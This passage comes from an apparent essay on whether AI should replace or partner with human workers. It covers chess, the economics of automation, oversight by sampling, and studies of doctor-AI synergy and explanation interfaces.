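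Automation may save less in existing workplaces than it could in ones designed for it. Gwern.net's *‘tech economics’ directory* attributes the slow progress of automation partly to companies being organized around people. Software that clicks through screens designed for employees repeats all the steps those employees needed. A company that rebuilt the process around machines could drop many of them.

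This argument counts against checking every task, but not against lighter oversight. Chignell and colleagues compare an AI to a newly hired programmer, whom a manager supervises closely or leaves alone depending on the programmer's record. Another option is random sampling. If the company above checked a random 1% of its tasks, it would need 50 checkers instead of 5,000. Sampling works well for errors that are small or easy to undo. It is a poor safeguard for payments, because a single ruinous payment would probably be among the 99% that nobody checks.

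### How long partnerships last

Chess is the standard example of a partnership between people and computers that ended. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The following year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where each man could consult a computer. Kasparov later described the match in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), an essay for the *New York Review of Books*. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but they drew 3–3 with computers because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

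In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" chess tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Kasparov reports that teams of people and machines beat even the strongest computers playing alone. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers, who defeated grandmasters with computers of their own. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing the programs to examine a position deeply. Eight years after Deep Blue beat him, a person could still add something to a machine that played better, and skill at working with the machine mattered more than skill at chess.

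In freestyle chess, the advantage of human-computer teams over computers alone did not last. The economist Tyler Cowen had used the game as a model for future jobs in his book *Average Is Over* (2013). Late that year, he blogged about a discussion among players that suggested the human might already have stopped helping. No single match shows when that happened. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the main international federation lets them use computers, top-level games now mostly end in draws. This may mean that the people add nothing, or that both sides play so close to perfectly that there is nothing left to add.

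The history of chess since Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 supports replacing people eventually, but not as soon as software outperforms them. A hospital that dismissed its radiologists at that point might lose years of better results from radiologists and software working together. Chess is also unusually easy to hand over to software, because the rules are fixed and everyone agrees who won. Chignell and colleagues note that it is much harder to establish that software is superior in medicine, where patients vary widely and some errors are worse than others.

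They expect most tasks to follow a similar course. At first the model needs supervision. Then it becomes useful enough to be a partner. Later it enters a "zone of uncertainty", where it is hard to say which tasks should go to the person. Finally it clearly outperforms experts and can work alone. Licklider also expected the partnership between people and computers to end, though he did not know when.

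Mathematics seems to have passed through several of these stages within months. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them, with almost no human help beyond the question. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026).

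The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was more of a partnership between Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude. By his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge guided the work from a simplified version of the problem to the right setting for the real one. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November.

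Alpöge contributed early, by choosing which ideas to combine. Only a second attempt without him could show whether Claude needed his contribution. But forecasts of how long people will remain necessary have a poor record. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s.

### Whether anyone can choose otherwise

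Barnett and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can prevent full automation. They describe technology as a tree in which each invention depends on certain earlier ones and, once those exist, arrives quickly no matter who is working on it. For example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on different continents. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. After more than 10,000 years apart, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency and cities with street grids.

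Barnett and colleagues argue that societies found it easy to restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them. Barnett and colleagues expect AI that replaces workers to be hard to restrict too, because a country that did without it would fall far behind.

Their own test leaves more room for choice than they acknowledge. If a doctor with an AI does nearly as well as the AI alone, at a similar cost, the partnership is a close substitute and a country could require it at little extra cost. Restrictions become hard to sustain only where replacement is much better or much cheaper. The history of chess and the arithmetic of checking suggest that the AI's advantage over the partnership will often grow, but at different speeds for different tasks. Simultaneous inventions are also much better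 evidence of what people invent than of where they choose to use it.

### Freedom from work

The remaining argument is that replacement would be good for people. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible'* raises concerns about the transition but grants the argument some merit, because many people spend their lives in jobs they don't want for pay that barely supports them.

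Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, accept that full automation would probably make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to live. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar conclusion from diminishing returns. Once there are enormous numbers of artificial workers, one more worker of any kind adds very little. Both point out that people could live on investments, rents and government payments instead of wages.

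Barnett and colleagues point out that children on traditional farms started work as young as five, until machines made families rich enough to send them to school. They also compare full automation to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. After full automation, everyone could be in the citizens' position, with machines in place of the migrants. They calculate that if output grew tenfold and US tax revenue grew with it, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each recipient more than $150,000 a year.

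Each step depends on a condition that automation would not create by itself. Children could stop working because their parents' wages rose, but full automation would take away the parents' wages too. Tax revenue would not automatically grow with output, since governments tax wages more heavily than capital and few wages would be left to tax. Qatar's citizens receive pensions because the state treats them as the people entitled to its wealth, and the migrants who do the work don't get the same benefits.

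Barnett and colleagues admit that people who own almost nothing could be left with nothing to live on. They think the risk is small in rich democracies, because social spending there has grown for a century and the wealthy have failed to stop it. But throughout that century employers and governments needed most people's work. Brynjolfsson worried about people's bargaining power once their work is no longer needed, and evidence from before that change can't settle the question. The case for replacing people is strongest for a single unpleasant task in an economy where the person can find other work.

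### Replies that better AI could overturn

Much of the evidence that people are still necessary describes AI systems as they were in a particular year. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported Google DeepMind's statement that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. This is good evidence against removing the programmers now, but it may not hold for long. According to *Our Servants Will Do That For Us*, companies keep software engineers because models cannot yet learn on the job, remember things over long periods or organise a large program well. AI developers are spending enormous sums to fix these faults.

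King similarly thinks that in science, people are still better at recognising which questions are important and which are merely solvable. A better model could learn that skill. Alpöge's choice of a promising toy problem may reflect the same kind of skill.

The case for replacing people is harder to make when nobody can check the results automatically. Mechanize's simulated workplaces can train a model only if something scores its attempts. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Unlike a proof, a school's phone policy can't be definitely tested, because teachers and parents may still disagree years later about whether it worked.

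Even a proof that a computer could check needed human judgement, though only for a tiny part of the text. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, observed that experts still had to make sure the theorem in the code was the one everyone meant. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, did this for the five theorems at the end of the proof and left the other steps to the checking programs. Better AI could further shrink the part that people need to judge in other fields, wherever someone finds a way to turn a vague standard into a test.

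### Replies that would outlast better AI

Some reasons to involve people don't depend on who performs better. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* in September 2026 (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that solving problems is only a proxy for the real aim, which is understanding.

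A day after the Riemann proof was released, mathematicians knew that it was correct, but hardly anyone could have explained why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still took thirteen of the necessary statements as given. He wrote it with the help of three AI systems, so AI can also help people understand a proof. But it can't understand the proof for them, however capable it becomes, any more than it can learn the piano for them. This is a reason to explain proofs to people, and perhaps to let students struggle with problems that a machine could solve. An engineer who only needs to know whether a formula holds can use it without waiting for an explanation.

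Customers may also want a person to serve them. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* gives the example of Starbucks, which sells a standard product that machines can easily make. The company automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, then reversed course. If customers value being served by someone, a better coffee machine won't make up for losing that. Hardly anyone feels this way about the second reader of a mammogram, whom the patient never meets.

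People also have a claim to choose the goals, whether or not they are good at choosing them. An AI might predict more reliably than a patient's family whether the patient would prefer a longer life or a less painful one, but the decision would still belong to the patient. This claim requires a person at the start of the process, as when a clinic sets the threshold for a "clearly normal" scan, but not at every later step.

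Accountability is the most common reason for keeping a person at the later steps. A doctor who makes a careless mistake can lose their licence, and a judge has to give reasons that a higher court can reject. Neither sanction has much effect on software. Chignell and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody could license an AI as a radiologist. Vara's European clearance has since filled that gap, but only for one narrow task.

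A person or organisation can be accountable for a machine without taking part in each decision. If a lift falls, its owner or manufacturer is responsible, even though nobody approves each journey. A hospital could likewise take responsibility for software that reads scans, provided that the law holds the hospital liable for errors and investigators can find out what went wrong. This may even work better than asking radiologists to sign more reports than they can check carefully and then blaming them for mistakes.

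In a criminal trial, by contrast, a defendant is entitled to more than an accurate prediction of guilt and compensation if that prediction is wrong. Many people think that only other members of the community, who can hear the defence and answer for their decision, have the right to send someone to prison. On that view, a machine could advise the court but would have no authority to convict, even if it judged more accurately than any jury.

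## Whether a person with AI outperforms the AI alone

Suppose a radiologist and an AI both read the same 100 scans and answer one yes-or-no question about each, such as whether a bone is broken. The radiologist is right on 70 scans and the AI on 80. Whether they can do better together depends on how their right answers overlap. In this invented example, they overlap like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
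|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 60 | 10 |
| Radiologist wrong | 20 | 10 |

The radiologist and the AI agree on 70 scans. Both are wrong on ten of these, and their agreement gives the radiologist no reason to look again. They disagree on the other 30, and since the question has only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right on each. A radiologist who always chose correctly between the two answers would get 60 + 30 = 90 scans right.

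A real radiologist will sometimes pick the wrong side. If q is the probability of picking the right side in a disagreement, the pair scores 60 + 30q. This beats the radiologist's own 70 when q is above one third, but it beats the AI's 80 only when q is above two thirds. A radiologist who tossed a coin at every disagreement would score 75, which is better than working without the AI but worse than the AI alone. Augmentation can therefore happen without any skill at judging who is right, but synergy requires the radiologist to do better than always siding with the AI.

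Now replace the AI with one that is right on 95 scans.

| | First AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 67 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 28 |
| Only the radiologist right | 10 | 3 |
| Neither right | 10 | 2 |
| Score if the radiologist always picks the right side | 90 | 98 |
| q needed to beat the AI | Above 20/30, or 0.67 | Above 28/31, or about 0.90 |
| Score if q is 0.8 | 84 | 91.8 |

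With q at 0.8, the radiologist beats the first AI by four scans and falls about three short of the stronger one.

The radiologist and the AI also have to make different errors. If every scan the radiologist got right were among the first AI's 80, the radiologist could never correct it, and even perfect judgement would not produce synergy. If no scan fooled both of them, both would be right on 50 scans, only the AI on 30 and only the radiologist on 20. Always choosing the correct answer would then give 100, and q would only have to exceed 0.6. Different errors therefore raise the best possible score and make it easier to beat the AI.

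### When overruling the AI pays

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* Their main condition, "Human Correction", holds if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the two disagree and the final decision follows the person. When the AI is more accurate than the person and the final decision always follows an answer they agree on, the pair achieves synergy if and only if Human Correction holds.

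The worked example gives the same thresholds. With the first AI, the radiologist rightly overrules it on 10q scans and wrongly overrules it on 20(1 − q), so the right decisions to overrule outnumber the wrong ones when q is above two thirds. With the stronger AI, the numbers are 3q and 28(1 − q), so q must be above 28/31.

The theorem is little more than arithmetic, like the earlier break-even calculation for doctors who overrule an AI. It doesn't show how to make people better at overruling, but it gives a hospital something simple to count once the true diagnoses are known.

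Campagner and colleagues checked their conditions on seven sets of clinical data. In each, doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The last column below comes from their published counts.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Share of overrulings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
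| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

The doctor-AI pairs did better than either the doctors or the AI alone only in the last three tasks, where the doctors were slightly more accurate than the AI on their own. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and the doctors were wrong most of the times they overruled it.

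Campagner and colleagues call this failure the "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can make people too passive to correct it. Their counts point to a different explanation, that the doctors overruled the AI too often. In the four failed cases, the doctors kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, and would have scored higher by always accepting the AI's.

These data illustrate the theorem but do not test what causes synergy. Five of the seven AI systems were simulated, and the large gain on spinal X-rays comes from seven doctors and only 12 images. The doctors also looked at every case a second time before giving their final answer, which could have improved their accuracy even without the AI.

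### Pooling the experiments

Researchers can find out how often synergy occurs by pooling many experiments in a meta-analysis. The experiments measure different things, such as cancers found, minutes taken or essay quality, so researchers first convert each result to a common unit. One such unit is Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by their standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary.

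Suppose radiologists read an average of 70 scans correctly without an AI and 76 with one, and the standard deviation is 10. The difference is 6/10 = 0.6 standard deviations. Small samples tend to exaggerate this figure, so Hedges' g shrinks it slightly. With 20 radiologists in each group, g is about 0.59. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. But g doesn't measure practical importance. If the standard deviation were 5, the same six extra scans would give a g of nearly 1.2.

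Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes (individual comparisons). Because one experiment can supply several comparisons, they used a statistical model that allowed for similarities between results from the same experiment.

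On average, the pairs did better than the person alone (g = 0.64), which is augmentation. They did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the experiments did not find synergy on average.

The average hides a sharp split:

- Where the person was better than the AI, the pair beat both, with a g of 0.46.
- Where the AI was better than the person, the pair did worse than the AI, with a g of −0.54.

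In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, people working with an AI outperformed the AI alone on one task but not on another, even though the interface and the AI's accuracy were the same. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time on their own, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were correct 55% of the time on their own, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

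Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That may be right, but a simpler explanation for the split could be that people mostly keep their own answers. Someone better than the AI then starts from the higher of the two scores, and each good suggestion they accept raises it. Someone worse than the AI rejects many of its correct answers. The doctors in Campagner and colleagues' data behaved this way.

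The results also depended on the type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the pairs seemed to do better than either alone (g = 0.19). With only 34 effect sizes for creative tasks, that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work contains routine parts that the AI can fill in while the person supplies the idea. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each did the whole job, and the person then chose between their answers.

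Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their four effect sizes were positive on average (g = 0.22) but are far too few to support a conclusion. The results also varied with the type of data, the type of AI, the year of publication and the experimental design. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, nor did the type of participant.

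*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same 74 papers and may explain the disappointing result for explanations. Few of the experiments gave people much opportunity to learn when the AI was reliable, for example by telling them afterwards whether an answer had been right. Explanations were associated with positive synergy in experiments that gave this feedback and with negative synergy in those that did not. This makes sense, because people who never learn the right answer can't find out which explanations to trust. But the reanalysis compares different experiments, so other differences between them could explain the pattern, and the evidence that feedback itself helps is tentative.

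The 2024 average is also a limited guide to real workplaces. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation in the synergy results came from differences between the experiments rather than sampling error, so a hospital cannot assume that its own result will be near −0.23. Many participants were crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. The analysis also excluded tasks that neither the person nor the AI could do alone, where the case for working together might be strongest. Publication bias is less of a concern, because journals would probably prefer successful partnerships and the average is negative.

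### The update with generative AI

Most of the AI systems in that analysis were simple programs that assign a label or a score. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents do almost all the work of finding papers, reading them, extracting the numbers and updating the results as new experiments appear.

For the October 2026 release, the agents screened 15,495 records and kept 420 papers with 1,955 effect sizes. Experiments no longer had to measure how the AI performed alone to be included, and most did not. The synergy result therefore comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments.

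| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Dividing the task | No significant difference | Larger gains on both measures |
| Explanations from the AI | No significant difference | Larger gain over the person alone |
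| Type of participant | No significant difference | Crowdworkers gained less over working alone |

The two analyses share almost no papers, yet their main results are similar. The second synergy figure is lower, but this is weak evidence that partnerships have become worse, because the confidence intervals overlap. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight unusual experiments, the newer figure also rose to −0.20, though it was still clearly below zero.

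The gain over working alone was again larger where the AI was stronger than the person. The AI outperformed people mainly in decision tasks, while the two performed about equally well at creative ones. The gain also varied with the type of data and output.

Dividing the task is the most promising of these findings because the person doesn't have to choose between two complete answers. If the AI does the parts it is better at, the person doesn't have to judge whether to overrule it on those parts. But the experimenters in the analysis chose whether to divide the task, and they could only divide tasks that split neatly. Such tasks may suit a partnership however people organise the work. Similarly, AIs that explain their answers may also be more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each characteristic separately, so they cannot separate the effects of characteristics that occur together.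 They also didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The 54 experiments that measured the AI alone may not be typical either. Researchers probably take that measurement more often when they expect the AI to do well, which would make synergy look rarer than it is. The gain over a person working alone may be overstated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. This could happen if small experiments with disappointing results tended to go unpublished.

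The agents may also have made mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from another company check 30 more. Its decisions matched the agents' on 90% of abstracts and 83% of full papers, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These results are reassuring, but the checks covered few papers. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it probably contains few experiments with the newest models.

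### Why AI predictions did not help radiologists

A single large experiment can show more clearly why a person with AI fails to outperform the AI alone. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and the experiment varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and gave a probability for each possible medical condition. It was never given the clinical history.

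Radiologists vary a lot in skill, so the researchers mainly compared each radiologist's own assessments across conditions. Most radiologists assessed different patients in each condition. A second group of 33 assessed the same 60 patients four times, at least two weeks apart, with different information each time. Another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the radiologists' unaided judgements with the AI's predictions was more accurate than the AI alone, so there was room for synergy.

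The radiologists with AI did not outperform the AI alone. Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the gap between those predictions and the radiologists' own probabilities by 18%, but it didn't improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

The AI had no effect on average because it improved radiologists' assessments of some patients and worsened others. It helped when it gave a condition a very low probability, and when the radiologist had been unsure. It did harm when its prediction was uncertain, and when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong. For example, a radiologist might correctly put the chance of a condition at 5%, see the AI's uncertain estimate of 45%, raise their own to 20% and order an unnecessary follow-up.

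Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent evidence, even though both came partly from the same X-ray.

Here is an invented example of the second mistake. Before looking at an X-ray, a radiologist thinks a condition is as likely as not. A shadow on the X-ray raises the probability to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. The AI also reports 70%. If the AI had independent evidence, the radiologist should multiply the two odds together, giving 49 to 9, or about 84%. But if the AI based its prediction on the same shadow, the right answer is still 70%, and a radiologist who answers 84% has counted the shadow twice.

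In the researchers' model, double-counting can make a decision worse, while giving the AI too little weight only wastes some of its value. An interface that merely persuaded radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore not correct the double-counting.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should read each patient's X-ray, given the cost of a radiologist's time. For most patients, the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely the two together. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the best plan would have given many more patients to a radiologist with the AI. This supports dividing patients between people and software, much as Vara's software does with mammograms, at least until someone can teach radiologists to use the predictions properly.

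Autor and Manyika use this experiment as their example of "automation overreach". They write that the radiologists' accuracy declined with the AI, but Agarwal and colleagues found no significant change on average. Autor and Manyika's explanation of the problem is more persuasive. They say the AI lacked the clinical history, and the radiologist had no way to ask what its number was based on.

The experiment is dated in one important respect. The radiologists' main advantage was the clinical history, which privacy rules and practical obstacles had made difficult to include in the AI's training. A system that reads both the history and the X-ray would remove much of that advantage. It would also use more of the same information as the radiologist, which would increase the danger of double-counting.

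### What the AMIE studies tested

Autor and Manyika also cite two medical studies as early evidence that collaboration works. Neither study tested doctors using AI, though Autor and Manyika describe both that way.

AMIE is a language model that Google built for medical conversations. Autor and Manyika say that specialists compared a doctor working alone with a doctor using AMIE, and that the doctor using AMIE did better on 30 of 32 measures. But *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 primary care doctors with AMIE working alone. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted both by text chat, without knowing which was which. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. The study is therefore evidence that the AI alone outperforms doctors alone (A > H), but it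 did not measure how doctors perform with the AI (T).

If anything, this comparison of AMIE with doctors supports the case for replacement, but with large qualifications. The doctors were not used to consulting by text chat, which suits a language model very well, and the patients were not ill. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* extends the comparison to treatment decisions over several visits and reports that AMIE again matched or exceeded primary care doctors.

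Tu and colleagues also gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' conversations and asked it for a diagnosis. AMIE did about as well with these transcripts as with its own conversations, and better than the doctors did. This suggests that the doctors were about as good as AMIE at getting information from the patients, but that AMIE was better at interpreting it. A doctor could perhaps talk to the patient and leave the first list of diagnoses to AMIE, although this comparison can't show how well the doctor would then use the list.

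A companion paper, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), did test doctors with AMIE, using 20 clinicians and 302 difficult published cases. Two clinicians read each case and listed the possible diagnoses without help. Both then revised their lists. One could use search engines and medical references, and the other could use those and AMIE.

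| | Correct diagnosis in the first ten | Correct diagnosis listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without help | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Clinicians with search | 44.5% | 24.3% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 51.8% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

AMIE helped the clinicians, so this is augmentation. It is not synergy, because the clinicians would have done better by copying AMIE's list, even though they could see the images and tables in each case and AMIE had only the text.

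Much of the improvement also came from having a second attempt and something to consult. Search alone raised the first column by about 11 percentage points, and AMIE raised it by another seven. In the second column, clinicians with AMIE did barely better than those with search. AMIE seems to have helped mainly by adding possibilities to the list. In 73 cases the correct diagnosis appeared only after the clinician used AMIE, and in 11 cases the clinician had listed it and then dropped it.

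A trial with GPT-4 had an even less encouraging result. Margondai and colleagues report that physicians with access to the model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### Merging answers by rule

The other study that Autor and Manyika cite, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), has the best evidence for synergy. The researchers took 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had already given for 2,133 written cases on an online platform, gave the same cases to five language models, and merged the answers with a formula. No doctor saw an AI's answer. Autor and Manyika say instead that doctors reviewed the five models' suggestions before giving a final answer, and that this worked better than either doctors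 or models alone.

The formula works like this:

1. Each physician and each model supplies a ranked list of diagnoses. Software matches different names for the same disease.
2. A diagnosis gets 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.
3. The formula multiplies those points by a weight that reflects how accurate the source was on a separate set of cases. All physicians share one weight, and each model has its own.
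4. The formula adds up the points for each diagnosis and ranks the totals.

Here is an invented case with one physician and one model.

| Diagnosis | Physician (weight 1) | Model (weight 1.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clot in the lung | First: 1 | Second: 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Heart failure | Not listed | First: 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pneumonia | Second: 0.5 | Not listed | 0.5 |

The model has a larger weight than the physician, but the formula picks the physician's first choice because the model also ranked it high. If one person and one AI each gave a single answer to a yes-or-no question, a fixed formula would always follow whichever had the larger weight, and would score exactly the same as that one alone. Ranked lists contain enough extra information for the formula to pick the physician's first choice in some cases and the model's in others.

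The merged answers of one physician and one model were more accurate than those of either one. Adding a physician also improved the combined answer of all five models, which alone outperformed 85% of the physicians.

The gain came from physicians and models making different errors. Depending on the model, physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases that the model missed. The models listed it in 31% to 51% of the cases that a physician missed. Because there are tens of thousands of possible disorders, two wrong lists seldom contain the same wrong answer, so correct answers collect points from more sources than wrong ones do. The models resembled each other more than they resembled physicians, particularly in their mistakes, so a physician could contribute something that another model often could not.

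This is synergy, but it supports a different arrangement from the one Autor and Manyika recommend. The physician and the models never conferred, and the physician didn't make the final decision. Merging their answers by formula avoids the main failure in the other experiments, because nobody has to decide when to overrule the AI. It also keeps the answers independent, whereas a physician who has seen the AI's list may repeat its mistakes.

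The result may not hold for newer systems. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and physicians added least to the best of them. Microsoft's more recent diagnostic study did not test whether combining physicians' answers with its system's would improve on the system alone. The platform's editors also picked cases partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues think the gains would probably be smaller in ordinary practice.

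They also don't show what would happen if the doctor responsible for the patient saw the merged list and could change it. The clinicians in McDuff and colleagues' study did worse than the list they were shown, and these doctors might do worse than the merged list too. Zöller and colleagues suggest, as one alternative, asking for another physician's opinion only when the first physician and the models disagree. This would save the time of getting a second opinion on every patient, but it would miss the cases where the physician and the models agree on a wrong answer.

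## Whether changing the interface changes the result

Zöller and colleagues got more accurate diagnoses from the same physicians and the same models by changing only how they combined the answers. But their formula replaced the physician's final decision. Many designers hope that people who keep the final say will use an AI better if the interface shows them the right information at the right time. To test this, researchers keep the AI fixed, change what people see or do, and compare the final answers.

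### Explanations

In early experiments, an AI's explanations may have helped people only by getting them to agree more often with an AI that was more accurate than they were. The experiments had seemed to support the idea that explanations let people spot bad reasoning and reject the answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) looked at how accurate the AI was alone. In one of the experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that explained itself, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. The other experiments had the same pattern.

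Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the answer and the confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the AI's highlights scored 88%.

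This synergy occurred on all three tasks, but the explanations did not add to it. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI's doubtful answers less often, but their accuracy did not clearly improve because they still had to work out which of those answers were wrong.

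Language models can write fluent explanations for almost any answer, which may make overreliance worse. In the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered eight factual questions using prepared AI responses, half of them wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them less likely to accept wrong ones. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people asked ChatGPT questions. They avoided being misled by its wrong answers 11 times, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source.

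*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with sources. Participants checked facts, such as where a study took place, that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged about as accurately as those with the full article, but people with explanations missed more errors. For complicated answers, the full article may still be safest.

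The explanations in this experiment were one-sided because the researchers told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones. A model told to look for mistakes might have done better. But many products give much the same kind of explanation, justifying the answer they have just produced.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested nine kinds of help with fact-checking. Online participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant showed each group a different selection of search results, quotations from web pages, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident.

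| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Only the search results with quotations helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong. (The small gain in the last column could be chance.)

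The effort of checking explains much of this pattern. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time and each mistake costs the user 50 cents. Accepting an answer unchecked then costs 10 cents on average. If the user values their time at $10 an hour, a one-minute check costs about 17 cents and isn't worth it. If a quotation cuts the check to 20 seconds, checking costs about 6 cents and is worth it.

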